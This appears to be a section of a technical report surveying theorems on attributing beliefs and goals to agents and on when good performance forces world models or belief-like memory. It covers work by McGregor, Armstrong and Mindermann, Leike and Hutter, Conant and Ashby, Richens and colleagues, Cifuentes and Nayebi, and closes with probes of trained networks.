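In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the observer chooses the agent's supposed belief and goal together. The observer invents an environment that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations, along with a success signal that the agent never sees. The agent's supposed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If the agent's policy does this, the observer may say that the agent believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed there. We call the environment and its success signal together an attributed environment (the paper's term is "teleo-environment"). It does not depend on the agent's real surroundings.

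Some attributed environments make every policy optimal. For example, if success never occurs whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask the harder question of when a policy is the only optimal one for some attributed environment. They prove that this happens if and only if the policy is deterministic.

One half of the proof shows that a policy that randomises is never the only optimal one. Any such policy is a mixture of two others that differ from it only in what they do after one history. Its success probability is the weighted average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well.

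For the other half, they construct a testing environment for any given deterministic policy. At each step, the environment sends a random observation and gives success with probability 3/4, as long as every earlier action was the one the policy prescribes. After the first departure, success is impossible. The given policy succeeds with probability 1, because its chance of not having succeeded after $n$ steps is $(1/4)^n$. A policy that departs at the first step gets only one chance and fails with probability 1/4, while one that first departs at the third step fails with probability 1/64. Any policy other than the given one has some chance of departing before it succeeds, so it does worse.

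Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 could replace 3/4. If success were certain at some point, the agent could do anything afterwards and still be optimal, so there would be more than one optimal policy. For the same reason, every observation must remain possible while the agent behaves optimally, since its response to an impossible observation would not affect its performance.

The three-label machine does very badly in the tiger problem, yet it is the uniquely optimal solution to its own test. So is a machine that always opens the left door. The similar construction in the previous section at least used the machine's own internal states, whereas here the observer uses only the policy. The resulting "belief" is that any departure from the policy would be disastrous.

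### Updating on not having succeeded

Suppose an agent is optimal today for the environment an observer attributes to it. McGregor and colleagues find that the observer can use Bayes' rule, with an additional piece of evidence, to work out what to attribute to the agent tomorrow.

In their example, the agent succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y, which it cannot tell apart from X. Action A succeeds only in X, and action B only in Y. Ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9, so an agent that cared only about future success would choose A. But this agent wants at least one success overall, and in X it already has one. Choosing B therefore guarantees that it reaches its goal, while choosing A gives it a 0.9 chance.

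The agent therefore acts as if it knew that it was in Y. The observer can describe this by updating the attributed belief on the observations and also on the absence of any success so far:

$$P(s_t \mid h_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad P(s_t \mid h_t,\ \text{no success before } t).$$

McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering because the update depends on the goal. In the example, the attributed belief in Y is 1, although the agent is in X nine times out of ten. The agent has no evidence that it failed, but its choice no longer depends on the case in which it succeeded.

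The proof that the rule works resembles the one for the Bellman equation. If the agent's remaining policy were not optimal for the updated environment, we could replace it after that history with a better one without changing anything else. This would raise the probability of at least one success, so the original policy would not have been optimal. The argument works only if this replacement is available to the agent. It may not be available to a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and the rule can then fail, as it does in McGregor and colleagues' version of the absent-minded driver problem.

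Ordinary updating can go wrong even when the agent's task looks simple. In another of their examples, an environment tests whether the agent always chooses action 0, but only until the first success. After that, it tests whether the agent always chooses action 1. Each step again gives success with probability 3/4. Always choosing 0 is optimal from the start. After one step, ordinary updating gives a probability of 3/4 that the test has changed. Continuing with 0 would then bring a further success with probability

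$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{13}{16},$$

while switching to 1 would bring one with probability 15/16. The updated environment recommends a switch, which would be a mistake given the original goal, because the extra successes come mostly in cases where the agent has already succeeded.

The observer can keep ordinary updating by changing the goal. McGregor and colleagues replace the attributed environment with one that behaves identically, except that no further success signal occurs after the first success. This leaves every policy's overall chance of success unchanged. In the example with X and Y, the agent now believes with probability 0.9 that it is in X, but it chooses B because nothing it does in X can produce a success signal. The agent gives Y a probability of only 0.1 under this description, whereas it is certain of Y under the other. As with prior odds and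 stakes, the observer has moved a quantity from the belief to the goal without changing the behaviour.

Both descriptions specify only which beliefs an observer may attribute to the agent. Many other beliefs fit the agent's behaviour at each step, and an observer could switch between unrelated ones without ever contradicting that behaviour.

### Agents that may be irrational

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is optimal for something. Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, often makes a similar assumption, although people are not optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. Their observer knows the policy and how the environment works, but not the reward function or the planner. The planner is a function from rewards to policies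 that represents all of the agent's rationality and biases.

Any reward function then fits any policy. The observer only has to choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the rewards are. This is a trivial result, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy also generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The following explanations need only a few lines of code beyond a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest available:

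- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always outputs this policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes, and it maximises its immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and it minimises its immediate reward.

A realistic account of a human would also have to state how strong each bias is, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would be considerably longer. Even if the observer found the right account, one that reversed both the goal and the planning would be almost as simple. The tiger counter's behaviour fits an agent that wants the treasure and plans perfectly, but it also fits one that wants to meet the tiger and plans as badly as possible.

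They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable planning, which no amount of observation can provide. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions.

If we know that the agent is optimal, we can rule out the planner that wants to meet the tiger and plans badly. But we still cannot tell agents A and B apart or rule out the testing environments.

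### Fixing the goal and varying the prior

Perhaps the observer has too much freedom because the goal can vary. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent whose goal is fixed. It observes its rewards and always tries to maximise them. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior probability and plans optimally for the resulting mixture. In the standard version, environments with shorter programs get higher prior probability, but a program's length depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine.

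Leike and Hutter show that the choice of prior can dictate what the agent does. Given any computable policy $\pi$ and an ordinary prior mixture of environments, they construct a new environment that behaves exactly like the mixture until the agent departs from $\pi$, then gives a reward of 0 forever. They call a prior dogmatic if it gives this environment a very large weight.

An agent that follows $\pi$ sees the same things in the punishing environment as it would in the mixture, so its observations never count against the punishment. The posterior weight of the punishing environment stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number chosen in advance. With rewards scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most

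$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to be worth more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, even a very low expected value is enough for the agent to keep following $\pi$.

When the agent cares only about a finite number of steps, for every policy there is a prior of this kind that makes it the only optimal policy on the histories it can produce. Another prior makes all policies equally good, although Leike and Hutter concede that the programming language behind it is unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

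A dogmatic prior hides the reasons for an agent's behaviour, as a testing environment does, even when the agent has an ordinary goal and excludes no computable world. An observer who sees the agent follow $\pi$ cannot tell whether it believes $\pi$ is the best way to earn rewards or follows $\pi$ only because it expects a bad outcome from deviating.

### Is attribution empty?

If an observer can rationalise any deterministic behaviour, we seem to learn nothing by attributing beliefs and goals. McGregor and colleagues partly accept this conclusion. They call their theorem a kind of "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour. They also suspect that we would learn little about a real agent by supposing that it believes it must act exactly as it does.

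The objection is right about the general claim that a machine has some beliefs and goals, which no behaviour could refute. But behaviour can refute a particular attribution. Suppose someone says that a machine wants the treasure, assigns the stated penalty to the tiger, and believes its hearing is 85% accurate. This implies that the machine will wait until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other. If it opens a door after one growl, the description is false.

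This still leaves the observer with many attributions that fit, and no reason yet to prefer one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired the formal approaches in this section, proposed a practical test. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As Biehl and Virgo describe his criterion, the stance is justified if it improves on the predictions we could make from the system's physics. (Their own definition, with its maps from internal states to beliefs, asks for consistency instead.)

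Predictive gain is useful to an observer who has seen only some of the behaviour. The observer in this section knows the whole policy, so there is nothing left to predict unless the agent moves to a new problem, such as the tiger problem with a penalty of 10 instead of 100. In that new problem, the description in terms of treasure and hearing correctly predicts the actions of a Bayesian updater that calculates its cut-off from the rewards, but not those of the counter. The description in terms of a testing environment gives no prediction, because it does not include a penalty. The Bayesian updater and the counter follow the same policy in the original problem, so that policy could not have shown which of them the treasure-and-hearing description would continue to fit.

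An observer could ask for the agent's policy over all penalties, with the penalty announced at the start. This would distinguish the updater from the counter, but again leave no behaviour to predict. Attributing beliefs and goals to the agent could still be useful as a short description of the policy.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of a system: a device description, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent description, which specifies a goal from which the outputs follow. They give both equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to infer which one the behaviour supports.

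Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the comparison. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the target". The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of weights, even when it plays without searching ahead.

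In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, it chooses a direction based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the four balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose it makes six moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. Their formula for agents gives this sequence a probability of at least $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac17$, or 1/28. If each move also follows a combination of last move and cell that has not occurred before, the formula for devices gives each move a probability of 1/4, or 1/4,096 for all six. The observer should then be more than 99% confident that the triangle is an agent.

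This works because Orseau and colleagues allow only four goals and assume nearly optimal planning, which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. If a goal could be "do exactly what this triangle does", every device could be described as an agent. They encounter a version of this problem when they consider more general priors. If the prior penalises devices for computation time but doesn't penalise agents for planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty for complicated goals. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends partly on how the observer penalises complexity, which is why they call their definition of agency relative.

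### Beliefs as more than a representation

All these replies treat beliefs as part of an observer's description. A realist about belief holds that agents have beliefs whether or not anyone describes them, and that choices are only evidence of what those beliefs are. A realist would therefore not be surprised that one policy fits many beliefs.

Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) shows that the problem goes deeper than choosing the right probabilities. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy the conditions of a representation theorem, and $p$ is the resulting probability. We could instead describe the person as having degrees of belief $b = 9p + 1$, which run from 1 to 10. At a lead of two growls, these are 9.73 for the likelier side and 1.27 for the other. They add up to 11, so they are not probabilities. But if the person ranks acts by

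$$\sum_s b(s)\,u(s) - \sum_s u(s),$$

where $u(s)$ is the utility of the act's outcome in state $s$, the result is always nine times the expected utility, and the preferences are the same. The theorem shows that we can describe the person as an expected-utility maximiser with probabilistic beliefs. It gives no reason to think that this description is true and the other false.

A defender of the usual description could say that it is simpler, and that the other description merely uses a different scale. This is a fair reply if a degree of belief is only a way to summarise choices, since both descriptions summarise the same choices. It is less satisfactory for someone who wanted the theorem to show that the person's actual degrees of belief are probabilities.

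Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that representation theorems can neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the rule that we should have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. If they are right, Savage's theorem cannot show that a successful agent must have beliefs of the usual kind, even when its preferences satisfy all his conditions.

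McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that attributing beliefs from behaviour leaves out the form in which an agent holds them. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of their number is 49, although both statements describe the same situation. An attributed environment cannot represent this difference. They suggest that this form matters for explaining an agent's delays and mistakes, and that describing it would take a good deal more formalism.

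For a realist, the Bayesian updater and the counter can therefore differ in what they believe about the tiger even if they always open the same doors. But the realist still has to explain what makes an internal state a belief, and theorems about choices cannot explain that.

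## When good performance forces belief-like memory

Most of the theorems so far concern what an agent does not need. Others assume that an agent performs well and derive something it must contain. The oldest of these come from cybernetics and control theory, and the best known proves less than its title suggests.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. They concluded that designers must model the system, a step engineers had previously regarded as optional.

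In their set-up, the system takes a value $s$ at random, the regulator responds with $r$, and $s$ and $r$ together determine an outcome $z$. A good regulator minimises the entropy of $z$, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose days are cold or warm with equal probability, and a heater can run high or low. The room reaches 20 degrees with high heat on a cold day or low heat on a warm one, 10 degrees with low heat on a cold day, and 30 degrees with high heat on a warm day. Matching the heat to the weather keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero.

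The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another in the same weather. Such a regulator can lower the entropy by always producing whichever of them is more common overall, so a regulator with the lowest possible entropy gets a single outcome for each $s$. It might still alternate between two heater settings that both give 20 degrees, but the simplest regulators do not. For them, $s$ determines $r$, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

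A regulator that needlessly alternates between actions performs just as well but is not a model in this sense. The mapping can also be constant. If insulation keeps the room at 20 degrees on low heat in any weather, the best and simplest regulator leaves the heater on low and doesn't respond to the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and does not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment.

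John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2023), calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has ever seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he argues that the proof at best shows that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the values of the system's variables and then acts on them. This does not imply that the regulator reconstructs anything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post, extends the result but includes the same caveat that these theorems may help to characterise an agent's behaviour but do not, on their own, establish anything about its internal structure.

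### A controller that needs a copy of the current

Francis and Wonham reached a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976). To see how it works, we can return to the boat in the channel, but remove the noise and add a steady current $d$. The controller sees the boat's distance $x$ from the middle and applies a push $u$:

$$x' = x + u + d.$$

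Under the rule $u = -0.5x$, the boat comes to rest $2d$ from the middle, where the push balances the current $d$. A designer who knows the current is exactly 1 can bring the boat to the middle with $u = -0.5x - 1$, but the same rule leaves the boat 0.2 away if the current is 1.1.

Now suppose the controller keeps a running total of the distances, $z' = z + x$, and pushes by $u = -0.5x - 0.1z$. The boat and the total can both come to rest only if $x = 0$, since otherwise $z$ would keep changing. At rest, $0.1z = d$. The controller therefore brings the boat to the middle whatever the strength of the current, and its memory settles at ten times that strength.

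Francis and Wonham proved that, for linear systems, some such memory is unavoidable. A controller that works from the error and drives it to zero even after small changes in the system's parameters must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a steady current, the copy is a number that stays the same unless something changes it. For a tide that follows a sine wave, it is a pair of numbers that oscillate at the same frequency.

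This theorem forces the controller to have memory, but the memory contains no probabilities and models only the current, not the boat. The conclusion also depends on requiring robustness, because the fixed push is enough for one known current and a boat that responds exactly as expected.

### When the decision comes after the evidence

A variety of possible decisions can also force an agent to remember. In johnswentworth's proposed repair of Conant and Ashby's theorem, an agent receives evidence and stores a summary of it before learning which decision it has to make.

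Suppose an agent listens to a tiger for a while and then learns the penalty $L$ for opening the tiger's door. It can open one door, for a reward of 10 if it is the right one, or walk away with nothing. If the likelier side has probability $p$, opening the other door is worthwhile when

$$10p > L(1-p).$$

With a lead of one growl the odds are about 5.7 to 1, so the agent should open a door for penalties up to 57. With a lead of two the odds are 32 to 1 and the limit is 321. If the penalty is 100, the agent should therefore open a door with a lead of two but not with a lead of one, and an agent that has forgotten which lead it had will get one of the cases wrong.

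If every penalty can occur, any two different posteriors require different actions at some penalty, so an optimal agent's memory must distinguish them. If that memory also contains nothing superfluous, it has exactly one internal state for each posterior. An optimal agent in this setting must encode probabilistic beliefs, but it can label the internal states in any way.

### Recovering a world from an agent's choices

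Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know about how its environment works. They assume that the agent sees the state, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. An observer gives the agent goals instead of rewards. Each goal is a sequence of things to achieve or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

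Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the policy of such an agent can estimate every transition probability. The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often an outcome will occur. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.3. The agent meets its goal if it begins with action $a$ and the lamp then lights at most $k$ times in ten pulls, or if it begins with action $b$ and the lamp lights more than $k$ times in ten pulls.

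| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ lights | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | $b$ |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | $b$ |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | $a$ |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | $a$ |

An observer who raises $k$ one step at a time sees an optimal agent switch from $b$ to $a$ at $k = 3$, and estimates the probability as $3/10$. An agent with $\delta = 0.4$ may also choose $a$ at $k = 2$, because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617. It must still choose $b$ at $k = 1$ and $a$ at $k = 3$, so the observer's estimate is either 0.2 or 0.3.

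With $N$ pulls, the estimate $\hat p$ of a probability $p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

The procedure can therefore estimate transition probabilities accurately even from a poor agent, provided the agent can pursue long goals. With a thousand pulls and $\delta = 0.9$, the error for the lamp is at most 0.046. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee no longer limits the error. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

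The goals have to extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next state, its choices put no useful limits on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not the probability that it will.

This observer has an advantage over the one who had to infer both beliefs and goals from behaviour, because the agent's goals are already known. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure derives the world model from a policy and a goal. Because they measure competence by the environment's actual probabilities, the observer recovers those probabilities, not merely beliefs that would make sense of the behaviour. If we assume only that the agent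 does nearly as well as possible by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

The theorem concerns the transition function, which describes how the world works and is the same in every run. It does not yet cover belief states, which describe the current situation and change with each observation, because in a fully observed environment there is no hidden state for the agent to have beliefs about.

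### Goals about states the agent cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. The agent may randomise if $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses its first action by tossing a coin, from which we can learn nothing, always has at least half the best possible chance of success.

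The agent may also be unable to observe the environment's state directly. The same estimates still work, even if every state looks the same and the agent never knows which one it is in.

The goals explain this. Suppose the lever is in a dark building with many rooms, and the goal is still about the first ten pulls. An agent that moves and acts at random will eventually pull the lever ten times. Each pull lights the lamp with probability 0.3 regardless of how the agent came to make it, so moving around more cleverly wouldn't improve its chances. Only the first action matters. To choose it, the agent has to know whether "at most $k$" is more likely than "more than $k$", but after that it can ignore everything it observes. It can even achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

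Cifuentes acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the set-up. The goals refer to the true hidden states, although the agent sees only observations. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. If all states looked alike, for example, those probabilities would not affect which policy is best, so nobody could recover them from that policy. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking longer, because wandering at random would then no longer be optimal.

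The theorem therefore shows that the agent must know something about the environment, but not that it must keep a belief about its situation. For the goals that the proof uses, an optimal agent does not need to remember what it has observed.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents under full observation. The agent chooses between having the lamp light $r$ times in a row and having it stay dark $s$ times in a row. If the lamp lights with probability 0.3 on each pull, an optimal agent prefers one light to four dark pulls, which have probability 0.24, but prefers three dark pulls, which have probability 0.343, to one light. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the lamp lights with a probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

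### The cost of merging two histories

Nayebi studies memory directly. After some history $h$ in a POMDP, the agent receives a test, made up of a sequence of actions and an event that may occur when the environment carries them out. The agent bets for or against the event. The bet has no effect on what happens, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly.

Let $p$ be the probability of the event given the history, and let the margin $m$ be the distance of $p$ from one half. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability $w$ falls short of the best by $2mw$. As a fraction of the best, its regret is

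$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{2m}{\frac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

At a margin of 0.25, this is two-thirds of $w$. An agent with low regret can therefore rarely make the worse bet when the margin is large, but it can bet either way when the event's probability is close to one half.

Now suppose the agent in the tiger problem remembers only the last growl. After "left", the next growl comes from the left with probability 0.745. After "right, right, left", growls from the right lead by one, and the probability is 0.255. Both histories end in the same growl, so they leave the agent in the same internal state, and it must bet on "left" with the same probability $q$ after each. It makes the worse bet with probability $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second, which averages one half whatever $q$ is. The agent therefore wins half of these bets, while an agent that had counted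 the growls would win 74.5%.

Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this. We draw at random a pair of histories that end in the same observation, together with a test. Let $A$ be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories although the test calls for opposite bets after them, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. The agent's average normalised regret is then at least

$$A \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

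If the margin is 0.25 and the memory wrongly merges the histories in 10% of draws, the regret is at least $0.1 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23$, or about 0.033. Conversely, an agent whose regret is 0.01 can merge such histories in at most 3% of draws.

The theorem applies to randomising and suboptimal agents, and it requires low regret only on average. However, it depends on which tests the agent faces. If nearly every tested event occurred, an agent could do well by always betting that the event would occur, just as the heater in the insulated room can stay on low. The theorem avoids this case by counting only pairs of histories for which the same test calls for opposite bets.

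It also doesn't rule out merging histories that call for the same bet. The next growl comes from the left with probability 0.745 after a lead of one growl for the left, and 0.829 after a lead of two. The correct bet is "left" in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to remember which lead it had for this test.

### Why the odds matter

An agent's choices on fair bets may not reveal the underlying probabilities, even if every choice is optimal. In Nayebi's example, a hidden device will produce either an endless series of 0s, with probability $r$, or an endless series of 1s. If $r$ is more than one half, the agent should bet on a future event if the series of 0s would make it happen, and against it otherwise. This rule is the same for $r = 0.51$ and $r = 0.99$, so an observer who offered every possible fair bet would learn only that 0s are more likely.

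The remedy is to offer the same test at many odds. At each of $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$, the agent chooses between a bet that wins if the event occurs and a lottery that wins with probability $\lambda$. The share of lotteries it turns down is an estimate of $p$. Suppose the event is that the next growl comes from the left, and there are ten lotteries, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent that has heard one growl from the left will turn down the first seven, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The true value is 0.745.

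Savage's observer could have measured a person's degree of belief in this way, with an urn in place of the lotteries. The difference is that the agent's success now depends on what really happens, so an agent with low regret must get the probabilities nearly right. If $\bar\delta$ is the average regret over all the odds, histories and tests, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

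With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 when there is no regret, but it can be as large as 0.15 when the regret is 0.01.

The regret has to be very small because acting on a wrong probability loses little. Suppose the Bayesian updater assumes its hearing is 85% accurate when the true figure is 90%. In the original game this mistake did not reduce its payoff. After one growl, it now puts the chance of another from the same side at 0.745 instead of 0.82, so it chooses wrongly when the lottery's chance lies between those figures. Averaged over all odds, it loses $0.075^2/2$, or about 0.003. With a wide enough range of decisions, every false belief of this kind lowers the average payoff, but only slightly.

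Nayebi shows that an observer can sometimes recover the update rule as well. In the tiger problem, if $q$ is the chance that the next growl comes from the left, the chance that the next two growls both come from the left is $q - 0.1275$. An observer who measured both chances after several histories could fit this line and work out how $q$ changes after a growl from the left. The method requires predictions that update linearly and enough histories to determine the coefficients.

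Like the predictive states discussed earlier, these results concern predictions about observations, so they don't cover differences between hidden states that never affect what the agent observes.

### From recoverable to represented

Suppose that an observer can recover a probability from an agent's policy. Does the agent represent that probability?

A simple test case for the lever is an agent that stores a list of eleven letters, three $b$'s followed by eight $a$'s, with one letter for each $k$ from 0 to 10. When it receives the goal with threshold $k$, it looks up its first action in the list. An observer can count the $b$'s, divide by ten and get 0.3. The agent never counts them, because in any single run it reads only one letter, which shows only whether the lamp is likely to light more than $k$ times.

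In the terms used here, the list encodes an estimate of the probability but does not store it explicitly. *General agents contain world models* counts any approximation of the transition function with bounded error as a world model, so the list qualifies. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that people have used it for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. A reader who expects an internal simulator will take the theorem to prove more than it does. The conference proceedings list the same work as *General agents need world models*, a title that invites this misreading less.

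Richens and colleagues are careful to say that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. But they also conclude that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations.

This is true if "activations" means the agent's activity across all the goals anyone might give it, but it does not follow for its activity at one moment. Once the agent with the list knows its goal, its internal state only has to determine the next action and whatever it will need later for that goal. The information the observer recovers is spread over many runs with different goals, and the program or the network's weights must hold it.

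Nayebi's theorem constrains the agent's state at a single moment because the test arrives after the memory is formed. The memory is a function of the history alone, so whatever the agent has stored by then must serve for every test it might face. If the agent had known the test from the beginning, it could have kept only what mattered for that test. The argument in johnswentworth's version of the good regulator theorem relies on the same order of events.

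The memory theorem still establishes only which histories an agent's memory must distinguish, not how the memory must represent them. An agent that stores its raw history never merges two histories, so it satisfies the theorem. It can also pass every test if it has a large enough table of bets. Nayebi proves that two agents whose regret vanishes on the same tests must have the same memory up to relabelling, but only if both memories keep only the distinctions that call for different confident bets. The raw-history agent fails this condition.

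Some of his other corollaries have names that suggest more structure than the results require. If the tests fall into separate groups, the memory must keep the distinctions that matter in each group, which he calls informational modularity. If a hidden regime reverses the correct bet, the memory must keep track of the regime. He compares such variables to those that emotions provide in animals, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. Yet a single long number that encodes the whole history would keep all these distinctions without having separate modules or any part that corresponds to a mood.

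The best reason to expect something more like a model is that agents have limited size. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical agent could store a separate answer for each. A compact agent that handles them all has to calculate its answers from something, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. But this argument depends on the agent being compact, which the recovery theorems do not assume.

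Failing to recover a model from an agent's choices does little to show that the agent lacks one. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have learned an accurate model and still plan badly with it. Its choices would then be a poor guide to what it knows.

### Is the conclusion already in the assumptions?

A sceptic could object that these theorems are close to circular. Nayebi's agent has to bet well on what it will observe, so it must have the information to predict it. On this view, the theorem shows only that good forecasters need to remember the evidence for their forecasts.

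This is a fair description of the memory theorem, though the theorem also gives the exact amount an agent loses by forgetting. Its wider relevance depends on ordinary tasks containing such bets, and many do. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a broken machine or look for an engineer. To choose well, the robot must determine which plan is more likely to succeed, even though nobody has asked it for a forecast.

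But an ordinary task contains only the bets that its decisions require. If the repair works 30% of the time and the search for an engineer succeeds 80% of the time, the robot can act optimally without knowing either figure, as long as it knows which is higher. To recover the 30% from the robot's behaviour, someone would have to vary the search's success rate until the robot's choice changes. The theorems are therefore informative about agents that have to do well across a wide range of such comparisons. We can't tell from the theorems whether a particular agent has to do so, because that depends on its tasks.

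Richens and colleagues state their theorem for all goals up to a given depth, but their proof uses only a small subset of them. An agent that performs well on only a narrow range of goals could therefore still have to know a good deal about one part of its world.

### An agent with one fixed task

The earlier conclusions still hold for an agent with a single goal. An observer who knows the rewards and sees that the tiger counter is optimal can conclude that the hearing accuracy lies between about 84% and 96%, but cannot narrow the range further.

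Counting gives the same result for larger problems. A fully observed environment with 20 states and 5 actions has $5^{20}$ deterministic policies that depend only on the state, so 47 bits are enough to specify one. The transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities, and one optimal policy for one reward function cannot determine them all, even roughly. Harwood, Faustino and Altair study agents of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of World Models in Optimal Reward Maximizers* (2026), one of several follow-ups that Nayebi lists.

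By the same reasoning as in the memory theorem, a fixed task can still force an agent to remember if two histories require different actions and choosing the wrong one loses a lot of reward. The tiger problem forces an agent to keep track of the lead in this way, but the problem in which resting is always best requires no memory.

Whether an agent must track its exact posterior depends more on when it learns its goal than on how many tasks it has, since we can always describe many tasks as one by making the goal part of the state. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem faces a new penalty each round. If it learns the penalty before it listens, it can stop counting at the lead that penalty requires. If it learns the penalty only after the last growl, and any penalty is possible, it has to remember the exact lead, however large. Both versions are single POMDPs with the same tigers, growls and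 penalties, but only the second forces the agent to keep a separate internal state for every posterior it can reach.

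## What trained agents are found to hold inside

Theorems such as Nayebi's imply that an agent with low regret on varied enough tests must keep certain distinctions in memory, but they don't establish what a particular training method will produce. To find out, researchers train neural networks on tasks small enough that the correct belief state can be calculated after every history, then compare it with the network's activations. Most of these networks learn from rewards or prediction errors and are never given the correct belief state during training.

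Most of them are also recurrent, meaning they carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In this report's terms, such a network is a machine whose update rule and output rule come from training.

### What a decoder can show

The usual method is to fit a decoder, a function that estimates the belief from the agent's hidden state. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, applied one to networks that had learned a task used in experiments with mice. A mouse smells an odour and gets a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In a harder version, the liquid fails to arrive on 10% of trials, so a mouse that is still waiting can't be sure any is coming. The task model's 25 hidden states record whether a reward is due and how much time has passed.

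The networks had 50 units each and learned to predict future reward, but took no actions. Hennig and colleagues used a linear decoder, which estimates each of the 25 probabilities as a weighted sum of the units' activity. The decoder accounted for 61% of the variation in the correct beliefs in the easier version and 67% in the harder one, but it also accounted for 38% and 41% in untrained networks with random weights.

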